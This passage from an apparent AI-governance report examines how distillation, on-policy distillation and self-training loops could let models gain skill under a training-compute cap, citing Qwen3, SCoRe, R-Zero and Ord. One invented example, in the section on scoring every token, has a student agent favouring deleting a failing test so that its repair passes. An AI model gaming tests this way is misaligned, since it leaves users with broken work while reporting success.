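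It is much less clear that any of this skill came from a larger training run. According to their developers, Qwen3 was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens, and GLM-4.5, which GLM-4.6 builds on, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 23 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the student's base and 4.4 × 10²⁴ for the teacher. Pre-training therefore probably took less compute for the teacher than for the student, and both would fit under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. As with DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, the teacher's advantage must come largely from its later training, its data or its design. Fine-tuning SERA on the trajectories took less than 10²¹ FLOP, at most about 1/7,000 of the compute used to pre-train its base.

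GPT-4o, Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol are the teachers more likely to be above the cap, although their developers have not published their training compute. Results for students of these models range from SWE-Gym's 14-point gain on a weak base to two extra tasks on Terminal-Bench. Neither experiment used more than 500 trajectories. None of these studies trained a student on tens of thousands of runs from a current frontier model, with the reasoning included, then tested it on new tasks with unfamiliar tools. Without such an experiment, a regulator has little basis for deciding how much of an above-cap teacher's compute to attribute to a coding student.

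## Qwen3 and distillation on the student's own attempts

The coding students in SWE-Gym and SERA learned from runs in which a stronger model had made every decision. When a student trained this way works alone, it makes mistakes its teacher would not have made and has to continue from situations the recorded runs never contained. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts instead. Alibaba used it for the smaller models of its 2025 Qwen3 family, and on one of them it outperformed reinforcement learning while using a tenth of the GPU time.

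### How mistakes compound

Let ε be the chance that the student departs from its teacher at any one step, measured in situations the teacher itself would reach. When the student arrives at step t, it has made t − 1 decisions, so the chance that it has already departed is at most (t − 1)ε. The training data give it no guidance after that, and in the worst case it loses every remaining step. Over a run of H steps, the expected loss is then at most

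ε × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = ε × H(H − 1)/2

The loss can therefore grow with the square of the run's length. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this kind in 2010 for programs that learn by imitation. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the version above to language-model agents.

In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The student acts, the teacher labels each situation the student reached with the action the teacher would have taken, and the student retrains on all the labels so far. After several rounds, the student has seen how to continue from its own typical mistakes. If it errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches, and recovering from a mistake takes at most u steps, the expected loss is about u × H × ε,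 which grows in proportion to the run's length, H.

The table compares the two cases for an error rate of 1%. The third column shows the result if the student never recovers from a mistake, and the last column shows the result if the student loses one step per mistake.

| Steps in the run | Chance of no mistake | Expected steps lost, no recovery | Upper bound from the formula | Expected steps lost, quick recovery |
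|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 10.5 | 12.25 | 0.5 |

Without recovery, a run five times as long loses 24 times as many steps. DAgger cannot help with mistakes that nobody can undo. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, u may be as large as the rest of the run, and the number of lost steps again grows quadratically with the length of the run.

The quadratic penalty does not always apply to behavior cloning either. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) examines when it does. One condition for avoiding it is that the total reward for a run stays within a fixed range, however long the run is. Software repair usually meets this condition because the tests at the end either pass or fail. In the example above, a student that fails a run whenever it makes a mistake would fail 9.6% of 10-step runs and 39.5% of 50-step runs,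 so its failure rate grows slightly less than in proportion to the number of steps.

Their other condition concerns how hard the teacher's behavior is to learn. Language models train on the log probability they assign to each demonstrated token, and Foster and colleagues show that this objective controls the error over a whole run. If the student can represent the teacher's behavior, and the behavior is simple enough to learn from the available runs, the number of runs it needs does not have to grow with their length. Asking the teacher about situations the student reaches then has no guaranteed advantage without further assumptions. But a small student may be unable to represent a much larger teacher's behavior, however many runs it sees. The case for on-policy methods is therefore strongest for small students, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

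### Scoring every token

On-policy distillation keeps DAgger's central idea but replaces the corrected action with a score for each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company published in October 2025, describes the procedure:

1. The student writes an attempt at a task.
2. The teacher reads it and computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens.
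3. For each token, a program subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's.
4. An update makes tokens with a large difference less probable and tokens with a negative difference more probable. The student then makes new attempts.

The average of these differences is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how much more probable the student finds its own text than the teacher does, on a logarithmic scale:

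KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = average of [log π_S(x) − log π_T(x)], for text x written by the student

Here π_S and π_T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign. The divergence is zero when they agree everywhere. It is called "reverse" because it averages over the student's text. Behavior cloning minimises the forward divergence, which averages over the teacher's text.

The invented example of repairing the sales report illustrates the difference. Suppose the student has just made January's test pass and April's fail, and that each possible next action is a single token.

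| Next action | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Log of student's ÷ teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the last day from the calendar | 90% | 30% | −1.10 |
| Undo the edit | 9% | 10% | +0.11 |
| Delete the April test | 1% | 60% | +4.09 |

The reverse divergence is 0.3 × (−1.10) + 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.6 × 4.09, or about 2.1, and nearly all of it comes from deleting the test. The forward divergence is only 0.9, because it is measured on the teacher's own runs, which rarely include the student's bad habit of deleting tests.

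This method scores every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 4-billion-parameter student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and ignores melting. The teacher's scores penalise the words that begin the wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from what the student had already written.

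On-policy distillation can only adjust what the student writes. If the student never considered the calendar in the example above, the teacher would have nothing to reinforce. Thinking Machines Lab therefore starts with ordinary training on saved answers, which can introduce new behavior, and then refines that behavior with on-policy distillation. In the terms used for s1 and LIMO, the second stage mainly elicits behavior learned in pre-training or the first stage.

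### Qwen3's comparison with reinforcement learning

Alibaba put its largest Qwen3 models through four stages of post-training, including two of reinforcement learning. For six smaller models, it used a shorter route that the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) calls strong-to-weak distillation. These models first trained on saved answers from their teachers. They then wrote their own answers and learned to match the token probabilities of either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active.

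The Qwen team compared this second stage with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter student. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces these figures from the comparison:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved teacher answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Saved answers, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Saved answers, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

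On-policy distillation raised the AIME score by 19 points, and reinforcement learning raised it by 13. On the science questions, the two differed by only 2 points. Distillation also raised pass@64, which is some evidence that it widened the range of problems the student could solve, as distillation from R1 had done. But pass@64 can also rise if problems the student almost never solved become slightly easier.

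The GPU-hours exclude the training of the teacher, which had already gone through compute-intensive reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B scores 81.4% on AIME 2024 and Qwen3-235B scores 85.7%, so the student had room to improve. A developer without such a teacher would still have to run that reinforcement learning.

Qwen3 is better evidence than DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student or SERA that skill can pass from larger training runs to smaller ones. The base models of those two students had used at least as much pre-training compute as their teachers'. Each Qwen3 model was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter student, 4.8 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3-235B and 6.9 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3-32B. A cap of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would allow the student but neither teacher. Even if the GPUs ran constantly at an H100's peak speed, the 1,800 GPU-hours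 of on-policy training would add less than 0.4% to the student's total.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for Alibaba's small models that also process images. Other developers have adopted the method. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten teachers, some of them specialists in agentic tasks, and then went through a second round with updated teachers. But Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, still combined its specialists' skills by training on saved traces.

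### The Thinking Machines replication

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result with public data. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on answers to 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. It then compared ways of reaching 70%. On-policy distillation took about 150 training steps. The company extrapolated from its measurements that continuing to train on saved answers would take about 2 million prompts in total.

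| Stage | Teacher's FLOP | Student's FLOP | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved answers to 400,000 prompts | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 60% |
| Then 1.6 million more prompts (projected) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ | about 70% |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 70% |

The company estimates from these figures that on-policy distillation takes a ninth of the compute if the teacher's answers are already saved. It puts the saving in GPU-hours closer to 18 times, because a GPU can score many tokens at once. If the teacher has to write the extra answers, the estimated saving is about 30 times.

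These ratios cover only the improvement from 60% to 70%. From the base model onward, including the teacher's inference, the route with on-policy distillation takes 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and the other route takes 6.1 × 10²¹, about 4.4 times as much. Nearly nine tenths of the smaller total goes to the first stage, in which the student learns to copy another model's answers.

The replication is also weaker evidence about large teachers than the table suggests. Thinking Machines Lab used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B, and counted the larger model's compute only to make the comparison fair. The student therefore gained its last ten points by learning from a finished model of its own size, built on the same base. Larger models had contributed earlier, when Qwen3-8B learned from them and QwQ-32B generated the saved answers.

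A second experiment isolates what the teacher contributes. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached its teacher's level in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. With shorter attempts and smaller batches as well, it needed 50 to 100 times less compute. In another run, the copy came close to its teacher after 5,120 scored attempts at a single mathematics problem. The lab concludes that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and that a student can skip the search once a teacher has found one. This fits DeepSeek's experience, in which R1's students mostly gained what its late reinforcement learning had produced.

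### When a tool call goes wrong

All these scores come from questions that a model answers in one piece. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs in which small models solved problems with a Python interpreter. A student without tools drifts away from its teacher gradually, but one with tools can go wrong much faster, because a single faulty call puts a misleading result into the context and everything after it builds on that result. The teacher's own predictions became more uncertain and more erratic in the later steps of such runs. A teacher that rarely makes these errors may give little useful guidance on how to continue after them.

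Their solution is to trust the teacher less as the two models diverge. For each step k, they compute dₖ, the average absolute difference between the two models' log probabilities for the student's tokens. They write the weight on the teacher's scores as a product of ratios between neighbouring steps, which simplifies to

wₖ = d₁ / dₖ

apart from an upper limit and a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the divergence over four steps is 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the weights are 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.5. The teacher's influence falls after the error at step 3 and partly returns as the student recovers. Training also includes an ordinary reward for a correct answer.

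The teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with extra reinforcement learning, and it averaged 61.6% over two AIME contests, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. Its students' averages were:

| Training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| 3,000 saved runs | 9.0% | 25.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.3% | 25.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 20.0% | 36.3% |
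| On-policy distillation with weights, plus reward | 24.2% | 43.0% |

Neither saved runs nor reinforcement learning helped the smallest student. The larger student reached 31.9% when training completely ignored the teacher after the first faulty call and 34.7% when every step counted equally, so the teacher's scores after a mistake still had some value. Under plain on-policy distillation, the smallest student did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. Once Zhong and colleagues added the weights, it did better with the larger teacher. Part of the capacity gap may therefore come from how developers use a large teacher's scores. The study covered only the Qwen3 family and one tool.

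### Correcting the earliest mistake

SCoRe, a method from Lyu and colleagues, uses the teacher more sparingly. They object that DAgger requires the teacher to judge every step as it happens, although it may only become clear much later whether an agent's action was right. In SCoRe, the student finishes its run first. The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then finds the earliest error and rewrites that step, and the student continues from there. If the student still fails after five corrections, they don't use the run as a demonstration.

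The student needs some skill before this can work, so it first trains by behavior cloning on about 4,100 of the teacher's runs. It then trains on about 10,000 runs from the correction stage. Finally, it trains with reinforcement learning, starting each attempt just before the student's original error. The reward is largest for a correct final answer and smaller for reproducing the teacher's correction.

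| Training | Eight mathematics and factual tests, Qwen2.5-7B | Four web-research tests, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| Behavior cloning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 22.2 |
| On-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B | – | 24.2 |
| Corrected runs | 46.1 | 25.4 |
| Corrected runs, then reinforcement learning | 52.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B teacher, untrained on these tasks | 51.1 | 27.3 |

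The 7-billion-parameter student matched a teacher with ten times its parameters, and so about ten times its pre-training compute if both were pre-trained on the same text. But the student had been trained on tasks of this kind, while the teacher was only prompted. Lyu and colleagues say the four web-research tests were absent from the training data, yet they also list one of them, WebWalker, as a source of training questions. With WebWalker excluded, the student still outscores its teacher by 26.3 to 23.6.

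Some of the gain came from giving the teacher the expected answer when it checked for errors. In one published example, this led to a strange correction. The student was asked which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" had earned, and it named an Ivor Novello Award, which members of Deep Purple had won. The teacher redirected it to the expected answer, the band's place in the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame.

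The student also gained skill from the environment, so a rule that attributed all of a student's agentic skill to its teacher would overstate the teacher's part. Lyu and colleagues set aside 200 tasks that the student had failed even with the teacher's corrections. After training on corrected runs, the student solved 17.3% of the mathematics tasks among them and 20.4% of the search tasks. Reinforcement learning raised these to 24.3% and 26.3%.

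The paper claims that correcting the first error reduces the growth of the loss from quadratic to linear in the number of steps. The proof assumes that a student who agrees with the teacher at a given step does as well as the teacher would have done on its own path, which is false if an earlier mistake has ruined the run. Lyu and colleagues call the result conditional. Their experiments can't show whether the claim holds, because they limited reinforcement learning and testing to eight steps, where even the quadratic bound is only 0.28 lost steps at a 1% error rate.

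### Saved runs as starting points

In *From Trajectories to Prefixes*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) get more training out of a teacher's saved runs without querying the teacher again. They cut each run at up to three points where a model trained on the runs becomes markedly more or less certain. A program replays the teacher's actions up to the cut, then the student takes over and earns a reward if it completes the task. The training update also makes the student more likely to take the replayed actions.

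The experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, with runs from the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1, in three text-based simulations. In TextCraft the student crafts objects from recipes, in BabyAI it follows instructions on a grid, and in ALFWorld it does household tasks. Each table cell gives the average success rate over eight attempts, followed by the share of tasks the student solved at least once.

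| Training | TextCraft | BabyAI | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved runs only | 83.9% / 91.0% | 84.4% / 97.8% | 38.6% / 75.5% |
| Saved runs, then reinforcement learning | 86.6% / 93.9% | 94.9% / 97.8% | 74.3% / 90.5% |
| Replayed beginnings | 81.6% / 96.0% | 94.3% / 100% | 70.3% / 94.5% |

Replaying the beginnings helped the student solve more tasks at least once, but training on saved runs followed by ordinary reinforcement learning made it more reliable in all three simulations. Most results come from a single run, and the two methods never differ by more than about 5 points. Replaying needs an environment that responds the same way each time, which would be a serious restriction for agents that work on live websites. Wang and colleagues discarded any beginning whose replay did not match the original.

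### What the teacher has to supply

The methods require different access to the teacher. On-policy distillation in its usual form needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student has written, and the two models must have compatible tokens, which is why Lyu and colleagues took both from the Qwen3 family for that comparison. These probabilities are easy to get from a model with open weights, but companies that sell access to closed models generally don't return them, so for the most capable closed teachers the method is available mainly to their own developers. SCoRe needs only text from the teacher, so anyone who can query a model could obtain its corrections. A typical correction took about 800 tokens for mathematics and 1,300 for search, including what the teacher read.

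Scoring takes little compute. Suppose the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter student makes 100,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each, and its 100-billion-parameter teacher scores them. By the usual formulas, generating the attempts takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, scoring them takes 4 × 10²⁰, and training the student on them takes 3.6 × 10²⁰. The total is 1/3,000 of the student's pre-training compute and a fifth of the compute used to generate the teacher's trajectories and train on them.

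A developer can reduce the need to keep the teacher running by having it score a batch of the student's attempts in advance. This can work well for questions with a single written answer, but the scores go out of date as the student changes, and an agent that acts differently also gets different results from its tools. Saved runs of the teacher also can't show how it would respond to a mistake that nobody had made when the runs were produced.

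How much a developer loses without a running teacher depends on the student and the task. Where a program can check the result, reinforcement learning can make up some of the difference. On Lyu and colleagues' eight tests, saved runs followed by reinforcement learning came within about 4 points of the method with live corrections. But Zhong and colleagues' smallest student learned almost nothing without the teacher's scores. All the agent experiments used students of 8 billion parameters or fewer on fairly short tasks, so they don't show how much a running teacher would help a 30-billion-parameter student repair software over 50 steps. Under a worldwide cap, it therefore matters whether developers may still run existing above-cap models, as well as whether they may keep those models' outputs.

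## Models trained repeatedly on their own filtered output

Even if a compute cap came with a ban on running existing larger models, a developer could still use each permitted model to produce training data for the next one. This method, called self-distillation, trains a model on its own outputs, which are usually filtered or produced with extra help or extra inference. If every round improved the model, a chain of permitted training runs could reach abilities that the cap was meant to prevent. In published experiments, models improve for a few rounds and then tend to level off or get worse unless new information keeps coming in from outside.

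### A model as its own teacher

A model usually does better when it can spend more inference on a problem. It can reason for longer, make several attempts and take a vote, or search through possible next steps. The loop turns that advantage into training data:

1. The model spends extra inference on a set of problems, which gives better answers than it would produce at once.
2. A check removes the answers that look wrong.
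3. The developer trains the model on the rest, so that it gives answers of that quality with less inference.
4. The improved model starts the next round.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017), the forerunner of AlphaZero, is the best-known success. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how it worked. A network estimated from a Go position which moves were promising and who would win. A search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, and so played much better than the network did alone. The search program played against itself, and after every 25,000 games DeepMind trained the network to predict the program's moves and the games' results.

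The network started with random parameters. After 40 days, 29 million games and about 1,160 rounds, it had a rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Without search, it reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's essay, the network could by then no longer meaningfully improve its predictions of the search. Training had captured much of what search added, but a gap of more than 2,000 points remained.

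Go suits this method unusually well because a computer can always determine the winner and a model that plays itself always has an opponent of equal strength. STaR (2022) applied the loop to written reasoning, which has neither advantage. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the model writes out its working for each problem, keeps the working that leads to the correct answer, and trains on it. STaR doesn't need a stronger model, but it does need problems with known answers.

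### Gains per round

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, combined STaR's idea with AlphaGo Zero's search. Their 7-billion-parameter model searched for solutions to 747,000 mathematics problems. It wrote each step as an explanation with Python code, and running the code verified the step (*Reasoning Beyond Limits*, 2025). A second small model learned to judge which steps were promising. After four rounds, the score on a set of competition problems had risen from 58.8% to 90.0%, 4.5 points above OpenAI's o1-preview. The final score includes a search at test time, so part of the gain comes from extra inference.

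Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the supplied problems as well. Two copies of one base model take different roles. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. If p is the share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, which should mean that the question is hard but within reach. The Solver then trains on questions where between three and seven answers agreed, and the most common answer counts as correct. The project's own page, *R-Zero*, gives average scores on seven mathematics tests after each round:

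| Base model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |

The first round produced more than three quarters of the total gain. A fourth round lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 46.5. Smaller models peaked earlier, and one with 0.6 billion parameters declined after a single round.

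In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on the same 4-billion-parameter base. The model's score again peaked in round three, at 49.1, but fell to 34.6 by round ten. They also measured the untrained model at 46.2 instead of 42.6, which reduces the best gain from about 6.5 points to 3. Differences in how researchers test a base model can therefore change its score by as much as the improvement they report.

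Other loops have kept improving for longer. *R-Diverse* (2026), which penalises repeated questions more carefully, reports that scores rose from 49.2 to 56.5 over five rounds, starting from what appears to be the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But on the 4-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues found that the method's best checkpoint in five rounds scored 49.8, less than a point above R-Zero's. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model that locates things in satellite and aerial images improved from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, but the sixth round added only half a point. Gains resumed when the researchers enlarged the pool of images, so they attribute the plateau mainly to the fixed data.

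### Checking answers and producing them

The loop depends on a gap between two abilities. Recognising a right answer must be easier than producing one, or the filter will have nothing to add. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the check accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. The share of right answers in the resulting training set is then

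pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the check accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model gets 20% of its problems right, 70% of the training set will be right. On harder problems, where the model gets only 2% right, the same check gives a training set that is only 16% right. If the check never accepted a wrong answer, the training set would contain only right answers, however hard the problems were. Running code comes close to this for some tasks, which is why *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which one model both sets and solves the problems, uses only coding tasks.

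R-Zero checks answers only by a majority vote among the model's own attempts, which strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. If a model is right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a majority of nine attempts is right 73% of the time, but if it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time. *RISE* (2026) uses the first case to explain why models that answer questions about images can learn from their own votes, and adds that wrong labels can damage a model when they accumulate.

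A model may also be too weak to benefit from self-training. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested Google's Gemma models on logic puzzles. One round of self-training raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 7.8% to 8.4%, a relative gain of about 8%, while a 4-billion-parameter model had a relative gain of 31%. The paper estimates that a model needs about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before the useful signal outweighs the noise.

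In R-Zero, the labels got worse as the questions got harder. GPT-4o judged 79% of the voted answers correct in round one and 63% in round three. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 72% to 61%, for VisPlay, a loop for models that process images. But Huang and colleagues don't think wrong labels fully explain why the models' performance declines. In a separate check with Gemini as the judge, the 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%.

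Li and colleagues also found that some questions lack a necessary condition or contradict themselves, so they have no correct answer. The Solver's answers to such questions tend to scatter, and R-Zero's reward treats scattered answers as a sign of suitable difficulty. The share of sampled questions that were valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Among the round-five questions that passed the filter, only 27.6% were valid, so filtering made the training set worse.

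One experiment tested whether invalid questions mattered in training. Two copies of the base model were each trained on 1,273 questions, including the same 766 valid ones. The remaining 507 were invalid in one set and had been repaired by GPT-5.6 Sol in the other. The copy trained with the repaired questions scored 49.9, and the other scored 46.5.

R-Quest first trains the Solver to reject invalid questions, then uses the Solver's judgments to reward the Challenger and filter the data. It also compares pairs of questions to detect repetition. Its best score was 51.9, in round ten, which was still less than 6 points above the base model. Without the feedback on validity, it collapsed in the later rounds. This is the strongest evidence that a loop can be kept stable. It doesn't show that a model can do this alone, because the Solver learned to recognise invalid questions from labels supplied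 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, although the loop made no further calls to it.

The labels a model makes for its own training do not always get worse. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labelled problems from an unlabelled pool, moving gradually to harder ones, and its labels became more accurate over three rounds. The model did not write the problems, so it could not fill the training set with faulty ones.

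### Help from outside the model

Several papers from 2026 use "self-distillation" for a different method. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) describes using the same model as both student and teacher. The student gets only the question, while the teacher also gets useful information, such as feedback on an earlier attempt. Training moves the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's, so the model learns to answer without the extra information.

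Kara and Ersoy found that step-by-step criticism from a separate critic model raised the average score over 12 attempts by 5.3 points more than showing the teacher a reference solution, and by 16.1 points more than reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. The criticism mainly changed the tokens where the reasoning failed.

The teacher in this method is the same size as its student, but it has information that the student lacks. In *UniSD* (2026), that information is the correct answer with its reasoning, or a reference set of tool calls. A person can write these reference solutions without using another model's compute, but if a frontier model writes them, the method is indirectly distilling that model.

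An agent can also get information from its surroundings. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one copy of a model writes questions that take several searches to answer, and another copy learns to answer them with a search engine. The search results contain facts that neither copy has to know. A coding agent could learn from test results in a similar way. This makes repeated self-training more plausible for agentic skill than for reasoning without tools. However, R-Zero and R-Quest were tested only on single questions and short programs, so their scores don't show how much an agent could improve.

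### Loss of diversity and model collapse

A model that writes its own training data can end up training on a narrow range of examples. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) measured the variety of the questions R-Zero generated. The variety score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then recovered, but mostly because the questions had become extremely long. Adding a little human data kept both variety and length stable.

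Li and colleagues sorted 200 of R-Zero's round-five questions by the mathematics they required, and three types made up 59.5% of them. The penalty for repetition missed this because it compared wording, which split the largest type into 22 groups, each too small to be penalized much. When they doubled the number of comparisons in R-Quest, the questions became more varied but the Solver did worse, perhaps because the stricter rule also excluded harder versions of familiar problems.

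Model collapse is the more general form of this problem. Suppose one text in a thousand describes a rare disease, and a model trained on such texts writes 1,000 new ones. Even if the model has learned the right proportions, there is a 37% chance that none of its texts mentions the disease. If none does, a second model trained only on those texts could not learn about the disease, and neither could any later one. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) describes how recursive training without outside feedback accumulates errors and gradually eliminates unlikely cases.

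The dispute is about how often this would happen in practice. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024 with experiments in which each generation of models learned mainly from the previous generation's output. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers don't usually throw away their real data. In a simple linear model, if each generation's data replace the last, the added error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is 10 times the error added by one. If each generation's data join a growing pool, generation i contributes only 1/i of the pool and about 1/i² of the error:

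1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

The sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. Keeping the old data therefore prevents runaway collapse, but it doesn't make the model better than its data. A loop needs a filter or some other source of information to do that. Huang and colleagues suspect that a form of collapse contributes to R-Zero's decline, since its later rounds contain no human-written problems that could correct it.

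### Ord's argument about compute thresholds

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, makes two arguments about inference and compute thresholds. One concerns models in use. His earlier essay for Forethought offers a rule of thumb in which ten times more inference is worth about 10^0.7, or five times, more pre-training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with

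10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP

or almost 10²⁷. A threshold of 10²⁵ would not apply to it. In February 2025 Ord wrote that this threatened to break the whole approach. By October he had softened this to saying that it complicates the approach.

Ord also argues that a developer could make such gains permanent by training on the amplified model's output and repeating the process, as DeepMind did with Go. He notes that inference spent during training counts toward the EU's compute threshold, so the final model would exceed it. He worries more that the EU's duties begin only when a company places the model on the market, by which time it could have gone through many rounds of training without anyone outside the company knowing.

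Ord also raises most of the objections. Extra inference often stops helping after a while. The loop might need ever larger models, or work only in mathematics and programming. As of October 2025, he had seen no company use it successfully on language models, which he says "should give pause". He also expects the most capable models to go on using the most training compute, because large models benefit from extra inference too. This last point supports using a threshold to pick out the most capable models for examination, but it is less reassuring for a cap, which has to keep every model below a certain level of danger, regardless of which is most capable.

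*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a set of slides for the International Conference on Machine Learning, adds that the training loop needs external information and that a model's capacity must grow from round to round, whether by increasing its size, its inference budget or the parts of it in use. If so, a cap on a model's size also limits how much it can improve, much as the size of Apple's student models limited how low their loss could go.

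Amplification on the scale Ord describes would also take a lot of compute. The hypothetical 30-billion-parameter student would need 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate a million trajectories of 20,000 tokens. With 10,000 times the inference per trajectory, generation would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a cap of 10²⁵ allows. Generation added almost nothing to total compute when a stronger teacher wrote the data, but in a loop that relies on heavy inference it could be the largest part, and a regulator who counted only the training step would miss it.

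Ord suggests either a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use long reasoning, or capability tests that assume a large inference budget. He concedes that the lower threshold would make a clear cutoff less clear.

### Ten runs below the cap

Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer carries out ten runs of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, including the compute for generating data. The developer could continue training the same model in each run (a continued chain), or train a new model from scratch each time on ordinary text and the previous model's filtered output (a restarted chain). The table gives the tenth model's total compute under three possible rules.

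| What the regulator counts | Continued chain | Restarted chain |
|---|---|---|
| Each run separately | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Also the runs behind inherited weights | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Also the runs behind inherited data | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |

Counting each run separately permits all ten models in either chain, and a developer could get around the cap by saving a model and calling the rest of its training a new run. Including the compute already spent on a model's starting weights stops the continued chain at the second model, which reaches 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can avoid this by restarting, but then every new model has to repeat its pre-training and has less compute left for improvement. To stop the restarted chain, the count must also include the compute behind each model's training data.

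Following data needs a careful definition. To avoid collapse, a sensible developer would train each new model on the output of all the earlier ones. If the rule added each earlier model's full total, including what that model had inherited, the total would double with every run:

9 × 10²⁴ × 2⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The ten runs together used 9 × 10²⁵, a fiftieth of that. A regulator would have to list the distinct runs behind a model and count each one once. This is harder than tracing weights, because text doesn't come with a reliable record of which model wrote it.

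None of these compute totals measures how much the model improved. Ten rounds of R-Zero made a model worse, while the same number of rounds of R-Quest improved the same base model. A rule that counts the training compute of any model that supplied data would add all of GPT-5.6 Sol's training compute to the R-Quest model's total because of one set of labels. A narrower rule might exempt small datasets, but the s1 and LIMO results suggest that these can matter.

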